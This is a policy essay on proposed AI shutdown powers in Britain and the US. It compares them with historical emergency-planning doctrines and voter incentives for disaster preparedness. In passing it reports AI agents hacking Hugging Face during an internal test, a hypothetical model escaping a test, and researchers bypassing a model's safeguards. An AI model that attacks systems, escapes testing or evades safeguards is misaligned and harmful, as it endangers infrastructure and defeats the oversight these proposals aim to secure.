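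Sobel's proposal would also require data centres used for AI to install the equipment needed to comply with an order, provide a secure line to the minister, and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. Breaking these rules would be a crime.

Eleven other MPs from several parties signed the amendment, and the campaign group ControlAI backed it. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the amendment would help if someone were developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The amendment's wording may not support his claim, because Sobel defines "used or deployed" as available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services. An unreleased model that escaped during a test, the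 kind of system Miotti fears, might fall outside that definition.

The bill left the Commons on June 16, 2026 without the shutdown power. MPs also voted 255 to 77 that day against a milder proposal to make the government publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

Clement-Jones took up the idea in the House of Lords in September. His amendment would let the state intervene when an AI model malfunctioned. It would also let the government shut down data centres in response to a threat to national security, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. He presented it as a last resort and argued that the government had no clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown.

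### "Britain cannot simply turn AI off"

The government refused on September 11. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC also reported that officials were considering further targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

The government's spokesperson argued that a shutdown wouldn't work and that companies were responsible, not that the threat was remote. That same week, the prime minister had acknowledged that AI posed "risks to national security". A higher estimate of the probability might therefore not have changed the government's answer.

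Both men wanted a power over particular systems and data centres, so the remark about turning AI off doesn't address what they proposed. The point about systems abroad is much stronger, because a British minister can't order a data centre in Virginia to close, and Britain gets most of its advanced AI from other countries.

But the government had already proposed a partial answer. UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026), published a week before the refusal, includes a government plan to let a minister order organisations providing essential services to stop using a supplier's product or service, or to disable it. The minister could do this if the product or service created a risk to national security. The supplier could be anywhere in the world, because the order would go to its customer.

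| Emergency | Sobel's shutdown power | The government's supplier directions |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system in a British data centre causes large-scale disruption in the hospitals that use it | Ministers could switch it off | Ministers could order the hospitals to stop using it |
| An AI service in a foreign data centre malfunctions while running part of Britain's power grid | No effect | Ministers could order the grid operator to disconnect it |
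| An AI agent in a foreign data centre attacks a British water company that has never used it | No effect | No effect |
| An unreleased model escapes from a test in a British data centre | Perhaps no effect | Probably no effect |

Neither power would help the water company, which would have to rely on its own defences and on a foreign government or company being willing to stop the agent. The case for Sobel's power therefore rests mostly on systems running in Britain. In a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly, Miotti said Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it "can't pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil.

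The government's position then shifted. In its October 12 announcement about autonomous AI, it promised to look at strengthening the bill and said the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). On October 19 it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Ministers would add detailed rules after consulting the industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

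Critics thought the new clause would give the government very broad powers. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. An AI developer might come under the rules just because a British energy company used its model. Smith worries that this will make developers slower to release models in Britain, and cites research that they already delay or withhold 7% of releases there compared with the United States. The clause she describes provides for inspection and testing, but doesn't include the shutdown power that Clement-Jones wanted.

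By late October the bill had reached the last stage at which peers could make substantial changes. Both Houses were expected to consider the new clause on October 26.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026).

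The bill covers a system if training it used more than $100 million of computing at American cloud prices and a company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that failed to maintain a switch could pay up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

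The revenue test could leave out some worrying systems. A new model has earned nothing in the year before its release, so the law might not cover it in its first months, when people know least about it. A developer that gives a powerful model away might never reach $500 million in revenue. Coverage would also depend heavily on whether officials treat each new version as a separate system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would settle many such details when it writes the rules for the department (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026).

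The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face attack either. It excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released. The reporting deadline would also help little in such an emergency, because an attack lasting a few days could end well before the report was due.

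The fines would also affect companies unequally. A fine of $20 million a day would ruin a company that earns $500 million a year from a system, or about $1.4 million a day. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, could afford to defy an order while its lawyers contested it.

By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3, 2027, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its prospects could improve in the next Congress. Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. President Trump could still veto the bill.

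### Kennedy's button and Paul's objection

Kennedy's simpler AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On September 16 Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, blocked it, according to the Turkish channel A News.

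Paul objected that the requirement was too open-ended and that Congress should understand the technology first. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy turned it down because another study would cause more delay. The bill can still go through the ordinary process despite Paul's objection, and Representative Tom Kean introduced a bill with the same name in the House on September 24.

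High thresholds like Lieu's partly address Paul's concern, because a small company selling prescription software would fall below them. But that company may have built its software on a large model that is covered. If the model's developer or the government switches the model off, the prescription software stops working too, whether or not the doctor has her own switch.

### Who pays

| Proposal | Who keeps the switch working | Who decides to use it |
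|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment | Data centre operators | A government minister |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of the largest commercial systems | The developer or the Department of Homeland Security |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of advanced models | The developer |

Companies would pay most of the direct costs under all of these proposals. Taxpayers would pay for the officials who write rules and judge emergencies, and under Sobel's plan they might also have to compensate an operator if a court found a shutdown unjustified.

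There appears to be no official or independent estimate of what any of this would cost, partly for procedural reasons. The Congressional Budget Office usually estimates a bill's cost after a committee has approved it, and no committee has approved the AI Kill Switch Act. British departments publish impact assessments for their own bills, but they don't normally estimate the cost of amendments that ministers oppose. A proposal for a shutdown power can therefore fail without anyone having compared its costs with its benefits.

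The equipment may be cheap compared with the disruption from using it, which would fall on businesses and patients who had no part in the decision. An episode in June 2026 gives some idea of how that could happen. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models after researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Roll Call reports that Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the restrictions later that month.

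The order was narrow, but it led to a complete shutdown because the company had no way to apply it narrowly. The episode shows that American officials could take a model offline without a kill switch law, and that the same decision could cut off users in other countries. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that dependence on foreign technology gives other governments and companies an effective kill switch over Britain's infrastructure. He supports a British shutdown power but thinks it solves only half the problem.

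### A legal power and a working switch

A minister with a shutdown power still needs government staff who can tell a real emergency from an ordinary fault, a way to reach the operator, and an operator that knows what to switch off. Sobel's amendment deals with the last two. It doesn't provide the staff, although ministers could hire them without a new law.

British officials may also know little about the system they have to judge. According to LBC, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute and offered it only to vetted American organisations. If that model caused trouble in Britain, the institute would have to advise ministers on a system it had never examined.

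American officials would have easier access to the companies, but CISA may lack the people. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November that Congress should check whether the agency had enough staff and money to keep up with new threats. Senators writing the 2027 budget had just proposed about $2.68 billion and protections for its staffing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. House Republicans introduced a bill for a pilot to bring in AI specialists from universities, laboratories and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. Neither proposal is specifically for shutdown, but the department could hardly use Lieu's power well without enough staff and specialists.

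Many businesses that use AI lack working ways to shut it down too. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. The figure needs some caution because Kiteworks sells security products. Still, ITPro describes the gap as widening, and a law aimed only at the largest developers wouldn't close it.

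### Reserves that make a shutdown bearable

A working shutdown mechanism is useless if leaders are afraid to use it. Gruetzemacher argues that they will order a drastic shutdown only if they believe society can survive it. Food, medicine and backup power would therefore reduce the danger from AI indirectly, by making the government's own response less destructive.

He divides containment into three levels. The mildest affects no more than one data centre. The middle level restricts computing and networks more widely. The most drastic cuts off critical infrastructure, including power, and could itself be catastrophic. He thinks the threshold for each level should be roughly proportional to the damage the response would do.

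A simple calculation shows why reserves might matter. Suppose an emergency would do L of damage, a shutdown would prevent a share e of it, and the shutdown itself would do S of damage. Ordering it reduces expected harm only if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds

q* = S / (e × L)

If an emergency would cost $1 trillion, and a shutdown would prevent that entire loss but do $200 billion of damage, leaders should order the shutdown only if they think the alarm has at least a 20% chance of being real. If reserves reduce the damage from the shutdown to $50 billion, the threshold falls to 5%.

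Now suppose real emergencies come once a century and false alarms once a decade. One alarm in eleven is then real, or about 9%, and leaders have no better way to tell which. These are the average yearly losses:

| | Ignore every alarm | Shut down at every alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Without reserves | $10 billion | $22 billion |
| With reserves | $10 billion | $5.5 billion |

The country does better to ignore the alarms if it has no reserves, so its shutdown power is worthless. Having reserves makes it better to act on the alarms, and the reserves are worth up to $4.5 billion a year. All of these figures are invented, but they show how someone could reasonably reject a shutdown power on its own and support one that came with reserves.

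In the same example, supporters would have to accept that ten of every eleven shutdowns would be mistakes, each doing $50 billion of damage. A leader who ordered a mistaken shutdown would struggle to convince voters that the policy was sound. The result also depends on the shutdown working. If it prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 10% even with reserves, and leaders should again ignore the alarm.

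Better detection would help most, and Gruetzemacher leaves it out of his framework. He says the most drastic measures need very strong evidence but admits it may not arrive in time. For accidents that unfold too fast for people to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading after a sharp fall. These wouldn't depend on a leader who might hesitate, so reserves wouldn't affect whether they went off, though reserves would still limit the damage. He considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable for shutting down critical infrastructure because a false alarm would do too much harm.

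Gruetzemacher also claims that governments could introduce circuit breakers with fairly little political difficulty, and that resilience is more achievable than slowing AI down. The events of 2026 give the first claim little support. The British government refused a last-resort power, and a single senator stopped a bill that left companies in control of the shutdown switch. His case for reserves is easier to accept, because food, medicine and backup power would also help after a storm or a war. But he doesn't say how much they would cost, and a reserve large enough for a storm would be far too small for a country that had switched off its own power grid.

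## How planning doctrine decides which threats count as remote

Officials can drop a protective scheme without denying the threat by planning for a smaller or shorter emergency, or by making protection someone else's job. A planning doctrine is a standing assumption about how large an emergency will be, how long it will last, or who is responsible for protection. Officials usually present the doctrine as a judgement about the threat, but they may have chosen it to fit their budget.

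One way to tell whether officials base a planning assumption on evidence or on the budget is to check whether it changed when the threat changed or when money ran short. No government has had a doctrine for AI emergencies long enough to check this, but four older doctrines have longer records: Britain's assumption after 1918 that no great war was coming, American thinking about nuclear shelters, French rules on who should stock protective masks, and the scenarios behind America's reserve of strategic materials.

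### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed forces to plan their spending as if the empire would fight no "great war during the next ten years". Peden (2009) writes in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939* that this was meant to help the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, secure the cuts he needed to balance his budget. That month the prime minister, David Lloyd George, told Parliament that the government had to pay pensions and the interest on its debt, and shouldn't cut education. Referring to armaments, he said, "There is only one direction in which you can effect considerable reductions" (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*).

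Ministers also seem to have believed the forecast. The historian John Ferris, in *Strategic Principles and Service Policies, 1919–20* (1989), describes an overconfident government that expected Britain to be secure for the foreseeable future. The ten-year forecast was correct, since Britain didn't fight another great war for twenty years.

Renewing the ten-year assumption allowed planners to postpone preparations indefinitely. Under a fixed assumption made in 1919, planners in 1927 would have had to start thinking about a war in 1929. In July 1928, when Winston Churchill was chancellor, the Cabinet adopted a new version. The British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates* (1928) records the proposed wording as "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". Planners then always assumed that war was at least ten years away, so if a naval base took eight years to build, they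 never had to start building it.

No obvious new evidence prompted this change. Earlier British Cabinet minutes show that ministers took up the question alongside a dispute between the Treasury and the Admiralty over anti-aircraft guns for the fleet.

The 1928 version of the assumption had safeguards. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised ministers on strategy, had to review it every year by June, before the forces drew up their spending estimates, and the committee's secretary had to remind the prime minister of this. Any British department that thought circumstances had changed had to ask for an earlier review, and the governments of the dominions, such as Canada and Australia, were entitled to ask for one.

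The prediction that there would be no great war for ten years was correct until September 1929, so the rule gave false guidance for only about its last two and a half years. But nobody could have known at the time that the prediction had become false, which is a good reason not to let such an assumption renew automatically.

### Whether the rule caused the cuts

British defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million in 1921–22 and £102 million in 1932. Historians long assumed that the Treasury had used the Ten Year Rule to force spending down throughout these years. Ferris challenged this view in the 1980s, arguing that the Treasury didn't have unlimited power over the forces' budgets in the early 1920s and that the rule had little effect on the forces' policies before 1924.

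The figures fit his account. About 87% of the fall had happened by 1921–22, much of it because the First World War had ended. Prices then fell by roughly a third over the next decade, so the later cuts were smaller in real terms than in cash terms.

Ferris points out in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26* (1989) that Churchill, who is often blamed for the rest of the cuts, reduced the estimates far less between 1925 and 1929 than his predecessors had in the early 1920s or his successors did between 1929 and 1932. He also cut only some of the programmes the forces proposed and did not reduce their existing strength.

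Historians broadly agree that the Treasury used the ten-year rule to control defence spending from about 1925. The rule probably justified most of the cuts and caused some of them. It probably had the most effect on new equipment, because an admiral who wanted guns had to first overturn an assumption the whole Cabinet had approved. In April 1931 the head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, warned that the fleet could no longer protect British trade in a war. He blamed both the ten-year rule and the need to save money.

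The prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the rule that year, but his foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, blocked him. Japan invaded Manchuria in September 1931 and attacked Shanghai in January 1932, and the heads of the armed forces protested again. The Cabinet abandoned the rule on March 23, 1932, so this time evidence changed the assumption within about six months.

The decision didn't change the budget, and the Cabinet said it didn't justify higher spending during the Depression. According to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, a chapter of Britain's official history of war production, the forces spent about £37 million on equipment in the year to March 1934 and £43 million in the year after. Annual spending didn't reach double the 1934 level until the year to March 1937, and by the year to March 1939 it was £273 million. As late as 1938, the chancellor was still resisting the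 forces' requests, arguing that sound finances were a military resource Britain would need in a long war.

The one respectable reason for the delay was that designers were still working on the Spitfire and other modern aircraft in 1934 and 1935, and the air force didn't want to fill its squadrons with planes that were nearly obsolete. A ministry considering equipment to contain AI systems could reasonably make the same argument, since this year's equipment may not suit next year's systems. But the air force used the time to develop better aircraft, so the government had modern designs to order when it approved 8,000 new planes in February 1936. Even so, only 4,500 planes had arrived two years later, and about 3,000 of those had been ordered under earlier programmes.

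### Kennedy's shelters

American presidents assumed the opposite about war and still got little money for civil defence. President Truman asked Congress for $535 million for it in June 1951. He wrote in his letter that the country had to assume the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and planes that could drop them on American cities (Truman Library, 1951). Congress granted about $75 million. In the decade before 1961, according to Time's *All Out Against Fallout*, the United States spent only $619 million on civil defence, or 34 cents per person per year.

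President Kennedy tried again during the Berlin crisis. His speech of July 25, 1961 set off a national boom in fallout shelters, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* recounts. Fallout is the radioactive dust that drifts down after a nuclear explosion, sometimes hundreds of miles away, and thick walls give some protection against it. Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy's Civil Defense Goals Announced* describes his cheap first aim, which was to use the basements and inner corridors of existing buildings as shelters for 25% of the population in major target areas. The Pentagon would stock them with five days' basic food, two weeks' water, first-aid kits and radiation meters.

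Congress gave him the extra money he requested within weeks. A year later it was much less willing.

| Request | Amount requested | Amount granted |
|---|---|---|
| Truman, fiscal year 1952 | $535 million | About $75 million |
| Kennedy, extra request of July 1961 | $207.6 million | $207.6 million |
| Kennedy, fiscal year 1963 | $695 million | Less than $130 million |

The 1963 request included $460 million for a "shelter incentive", a subsidy for schools, hospitals and other non-profit institutions that built shelter space. Kennedy complained in a letter that the committees responsible had still not held hearings on the subsidy. In July 1962 he told reporters that "when the skies are clear, no one is interested", according to Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Pushes Fallout Shelters*. The House eventually passed a shelter bill in 1963, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in 1964.

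His officials had worked hard on their assumptions. The Department of Defense's *Fallout Shelter Program* (1963) says the department had spent two years simulating nuclear attacks of many types and sizes. It defined the main purpose of civil defence as limiting the damage from a large attack and preparing for the earliest possible recovery.

### Why the Pentagon lost interest

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, also asked how the Soviet Union would respond if America protected its people. His analysts compared what it would cost the United States to save more lives with what it would cost the Soviets to put those lives back at risk, a measure called the cost-exchange ratio:

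cost-exchange ratio = defender's cost of the protection / attacker's cost of cancelling it

Suppose blast shelters that would save another million people cost $1 billion, and the Soviets could cancel the gain by spending $250 million on extra missiles. The ratio of American to Soviet costs would be 4 to 1. In studies from 1963 and 1964, the analysts found that the Soviets usually had a cost advantage, and that it grew as the United States tried to protect a larger share of its population.

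Fallout shelters did better in these studies than blast shelters or missile defences, because existing buildings already provided much of the protection. McNamara argued for years that missile defences would be of little use without fallout shelters, since an attacker could explode weapons outside the defended area and let the fallout drift in.

By 1965, however, McNamara had made "assured destruction" the main measure of whether America had enough weapons. The aim was to deter a Soviet attack by making sure the United States could devastate the Soviet Union in return. He suggested that the ability to kill a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and destroy about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. Americans wouldn't need shelters if deterrence worked, and shelters wouldn't save their cities if it failed.

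Some supporters of this doctrine went further and thought that protecting citizens was dangerous, because the Soviets also needed to be confident that they could retaliate. If the United States sheltered its population, the Soviets might build more missiles to restore the threat, or suspect that the Americans were preparing to strike first.

The claims that shelters were pointless and that they were destabilising are hard to reconcile, because shelters that would save few people should have worried the Soviets very little. The claims could both be true if Soviet planners were likely to overestimate the shelters, but no cost study could settle that question of psychology. Kennedy had avoided the problem by describing civil defence as insurance in case an enemy miscalculated, an argument that doesn't depend on shelters making an attack less likely.

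Congress had refused most of Truman's request in 1951 and most of Kennedy's in 1962, before McNamara adopted assured destruction, so the doctrine can't explain the collapse in funding. It did give later administrations a reason to stop asking for money. Appropriations kept shrinking in the late 1960s, and President Nixon requested even less, although he said he was interested in civil defence. Nobody formally ended the assumption, but the shelter programme faded as officials turned to planning for natural disasters.

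The cost-exchange argument applies to only some AI emergencies. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen might choose one that the national vaccine reserve doesn't cover. An AI system that breaks a power grid by mistake isn't trying to defeat the backup, so officials have no opponent's costs to compare with their own.

### France's masks

France built its mask stockpile in the 2000s, after officials drew up a plan in 2004 for a bird flu pandemic. By 2009 the stockpile held 1.6 billion surgical masks, which mainly stop the wearer from infecting others, and 600 million tighter-fitting FFP2 masks, which protect the wearer, according to a resolution proposed in the Sénat, the upper house of parliament.

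The 2009 swine flu pandemic was much milder than the planners had feared. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine but vaccinated only about six million people. Critics accused the government of overreacting, and members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, heard about that criticism again in 2020.

In 2011 a public health council advised that fewer health workers needed FFP2 masks. In May 2013 the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which coordinates crisis planning for the prime minister, issued a doctrine on protecting workers from dangerous respiratory diseases. It made public and private employers responsible "for building up stocks of masks" to protect their staff (quoted in French in Mediapart, 2020), so hospitals had to buy their own.

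A Sénat inquiry later found that officials had read more into these documents than they contained. It reported that neither document suggested giving up the state's FFP2 stock, and that the 2011 advice explicitly recommended keeping a state stock of masks. Officials let the FFP2 stock fall anyway, from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. An Assemblée nationale inquiry also referred to "supposed" changes in doctrine.

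Marisol Touraine, health minister from 2012 to 2017, told the Assemblée nationale that her government hadn't changed the doctrine on masks and had followed the 2011 advice. She also said there were 730 million surgical masks when she took office. If the figure for 2009 is right, more than half the surgical masks were gone before the 2013 doctrine existed, so the doctrine can't have caused that part of the decline. It better explains the loss of the FFP2 masks, though that had also begun earlier.

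| | Surgical masks | FFP2 masks |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.6 billion | 600 million |
| May 2016 | 750 million | 700,000 |
| March 2020 | 117 million | None |

The last big fall in the mask stock came from a decision not to replace old masks. Most of the surgical masks dated from 2005 to 2009, according to François Bourdillon, who ran the public health agency that inherited them and testified to the Assemblée nationale. After tests, officials wrote off most of the stock in 2018. The Sénat inquiry blamed the 2020 shortage directly on the 2018 decision by Jérôme Salomon, a senior health ministry official, not to replace the masks, though it also blamed earlier choices, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Pénurie de masques*.

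An expert group led by the infectious disease specialist Jean-Paul Stahl had suggested a stock of a billion masks, but Salomon no longer wanted a large stock sitting idle. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Le Sénat cible la gestion pré-Covid de Jérôme Salomon*, emails published by the inquiry show that "stock" was then replaced with "need" in the experts' report. This is the clearest case among the four of someone changing the evidence to suit the doctrine.

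Officials now planned to keep a small buffer of masks and buy more when they needed them. The Assemblée nationale inquiry concluded that they hadn't allowed enough for a breakdown in supply. Supply is likely to break down in a pandemic because every country wants masks at once. Bourdillon had warned Salomon in September 2018 that the stock couldn't protect the country in an epidemic, and Salomon told him to order 100 million masks. Bourdillon's agency placed the order in July 2019, but only 32 million arrived that year and the rest came in February 2020, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *L'ex-patron de Santé publique France déplore que des décideurs n'aient pas cru*. The full order was a tenth of what the experts had suggested. It arrived 17 months after Bourdillon's warning, and almost all of that time passed before masks became scarce worldwide.

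Covid-19 ended the doctrine in practice. The French state had 117 million surgical masks in March 2020, fewer than two per person, and had to reserve them for medical staff.

### How long a war the Pentagon plans for

The US National Defense Stockpile holds metals and other materials that the country might be unable to import in a war. Planners work out how much to keep by estimating the shortage. In its simplest form the calculation is

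requirement = length of war × (yearly wartime demand − yearly reliable supply)

Suppose a country would use 10,000 tonnes of a metal each year in wartime and could count on getting 6,000. It would need to stockpile 12,000 tonnes for a three-year war but only 4,000 for a one-year war. If planners change the assumed length from three years to one, 8,000 of the 12,000 tonnes become surplus. The assumption about supply matters as much. If the country could count on only 3,000 tonnes a year, it would need to stockpile 21,000 tonnes for a three-year war.

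The National Academies' *Stockpile History* describes a programme whose requirements changed, as did the political views surrounding it. Planners in the early Cold War assumed a war would last five years. They cut this to three years in 1958 and to one in 1973, when Nixon argued that selling the surplus would help hold down prices. In 1976 the Ford administration restored the three-year assumption. The oil embargo of late 1973 had given officials good reason to trust imports less, but this was evidence about supply. It's difficult to see what they could have learned about the Soviet Union that would justify cutting the expected length of a war by two-thirds and then tripling it.

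The end of the Cold War was real evidence that a long war had become less likely, and planners again assumed a shorter one. Congress authorised large sales from the stockpile, and the government put the proceeds into other federal and defence programmes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Revitalizing the National Defense Stockpile for an Era of Great-Power Competition*. Legislators therefore had a financial reason to accept a low requirement. According to the investment firm Konvoy, the stockpile's value fell from $7.1 billion in 1992 to $888 million in 2021, and officials declared 99% of what remained in 1997 to be excess.

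When planners later considered a more demanding emergency, they found the stockpile far too small. The Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Access to Strategic and Critical Materials* puts the shortfall at $13.5 billion. Most of the missing material would supply civilian infrastructure during a war. The programme normally pays for new materials by selling old ones, which is hard once most of the old ones are gone.

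Congress began to reverse course in 2022, when it considered the largest new appropriations for stockpile purchases in more than 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2023 NDAA* (2022). The rebuilding sped up in 2025. Konvoy reports that the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, that year's main tax and spending law, added $2 billion to the stockpile's fund, and that the Defense Department planned to buy up to $1 billion of materials. The $2 billion would close only about 15% of the gap. Project Vault, a proposed $12 billion reserve, would also serve commercial companies.

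The argument over how long a war to plan for has also returned. An article in War on the Rocks proposes stockpiling enough critical minerals to meet American demand for three years, in case of a long war with China.

### Who could object, and when

Critics had very different opportunities to challenge the four doctrines.

| | Who set it | Who could challenge it | Expiry or review | Required test |
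|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Year Rule, from 1928 | The Cabinet | Any department or dominion government | Yearly review, no expiry | None beyond the review |
| Assured destruction | The defence secretary | Congress, mainly through the budget | None | None, though officials simulated attacks |
| French mask doctrine | The prime minister's security secretariat | Health officials, with no clear procedure | None apparent | None apparent |
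| US stockpile scenario | The defence secretary | Congress and its auditors | New report every two years | Assumptions reported to Congress |

Britain's safeguards seem well designed and worked fairly well. The Cabinet dropped the rule within months of Japan's attacks, although MacDonald's failure in 1931 shows that even a prime minister could lose the argument when there was no crisis. The weakness was that departments had to prove circumstances had changed. If the rule had expired each year, the Treasury would have had to make the case for keeping it.

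American law requires much more openness about the stockpile. The U.S. Code's *Biennial report on stockpile requirements* obliges the defence secretary to tell Congress the assumed length and intensity of the war, so legislators can see that the secretary is planning for one year of war rather than three. Congress can also ask for an outside check. In 2024 its auditors at the GAO examined how the defence department set the requirements and whether it had told Congress about changes and risks. According to the research institute IDA, the department began to consider a broader range of scenarios after 2009.

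But the same law requires the scenario to be consistent with the one the department uses for its budget. This is sensible, since it would be odd to buy metal for a three-year war and ammunition for a one-year war. However, if the war in the budget scenario is too short, the stockpile requirement will also be too low. An independent estimate would expose the shortfall, even if it had no effect on the budget.

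France did worst in this comparison. The 2013 doctrine moved the duty to buy masks from the government to thousands of employers, and no one seems to have been responsible for counting what they bought. Bourdillon asked the ministry for a "clear doctrine" on what the state's masks were for, five years after the secretariat had supposedly provided one. A government that makes companies responsible for AI backups could repeat this mistake if it doesn't count them.

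Budget pressure explains more of the timing of these planning assumptions than evidence about the threat does. Evidence did matter when Germany was defeated, when Japan attacked China and when the Soviet Union collapsed. But the British Cabinet made its Ten Year Rule permanent during a dispute over guns, Congress refused to pay for shelters before the Pentagon had a theory against them, and French officials let their mask stockpile shrink partly because of advice that had recommended keeping some. In each case, the assumption that the threat was remote then made it harder to ask for the funding to be restored.

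The UK's treatment of AI as a chronic risk is harder to test than the Ten Year Rule because it contains no date or duration that events could contradict. Officials could add a testable assumption, such as that no AI failure before 2030 will shut down a hospital network for more than three days, and agree to reconsider it after any such shutdown that lasts more than a day. They might well get the numbers wrong, but a hospital manager whose systems had just been down for two days could then demand the review they had promised.

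## Whether elected governments neglect quiet threats or overspend on frightening ones

President Kennedy thought Congress refused to fund shelters because nobody is interested in civil defence when the skies are clear. Many political scientists likewise think politicians don't prepare for threats because voters don't reward them for it. Critics of American counter-terrorism make nearly the opposite complaint, that frightened voters let governments spend enormous sums on dangers that are very unlikely to hurt them.

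A ministry considering AI resilience needs to know how far each complaint is right. If voters ignore quiet threats, its resilience budget is probably too small. If they overreact to frightening ones, a single alarming incident could lead the government to spend too much, or to spend on the wrong things.

### What voters reward

The best-known evidence of neglect comes from American counties. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and presidential votes in every state except Alaska, for the five elections from 1988 to 2004. They sorted the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and training for firefighters. Then they estimated

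vote share = county + year + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

where the vote share is that of the president's party. The county term allows for places that always lean one way, and the year term allows for national conditions such as economic growth. Relief and preparedness are logarithms of the spending per person in the three years before the election.

When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Federal budgets were consistent with this incentive, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

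Healy and Malhotra also estimated what this imbalance costs. An extra 1% of preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the extra spending saved $49.4 million and cost $6.7 million, or about $7.37 saved per dollar in one cycle. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, and the total rises to about $15 per dollar when later savings are included, after allowing 4% a year for interest and 6% for wear.

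People often quote the $15 without its margin of error. The uncertainty in the 0.105% alone means the saving could be anywhere from about $3 to $27 per dollar. The $15 is also an average over the projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the best project it turned down would probably save less. The figure is based on floods and storms, which happen often enough to measure, so it can't be used to estimate the saving from AI resilience.

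Voters ignored even preparedness projects that started and finished within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit probably isn't the main reason for their indifference. Large projects won no more votes than small ones. The clearest difference was between relief paid directly to individuals, which won votes, and relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris, which won none. Voters may simply have been rewarding direct payments. Hardly any preparedness money took that form, so the data can't show whether they would have rewarded it too.

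### Whether voters want prevention

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that election results show what voters rewarded, which may differ from what they wanted. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults to choose whether prevention or relief should have priority, and 69% chose prevention while 20% chose relief. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrust the government also put prevention first.

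The survey included an experiment with imaginary governors seeking re-election. Each respondent judged one governor who had raised spending on prevention and one who hadn't, as well as one who had raised spending on relief and one who hadn't. Respondents read that the extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising spending on prevention still helped the governor, 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief did.

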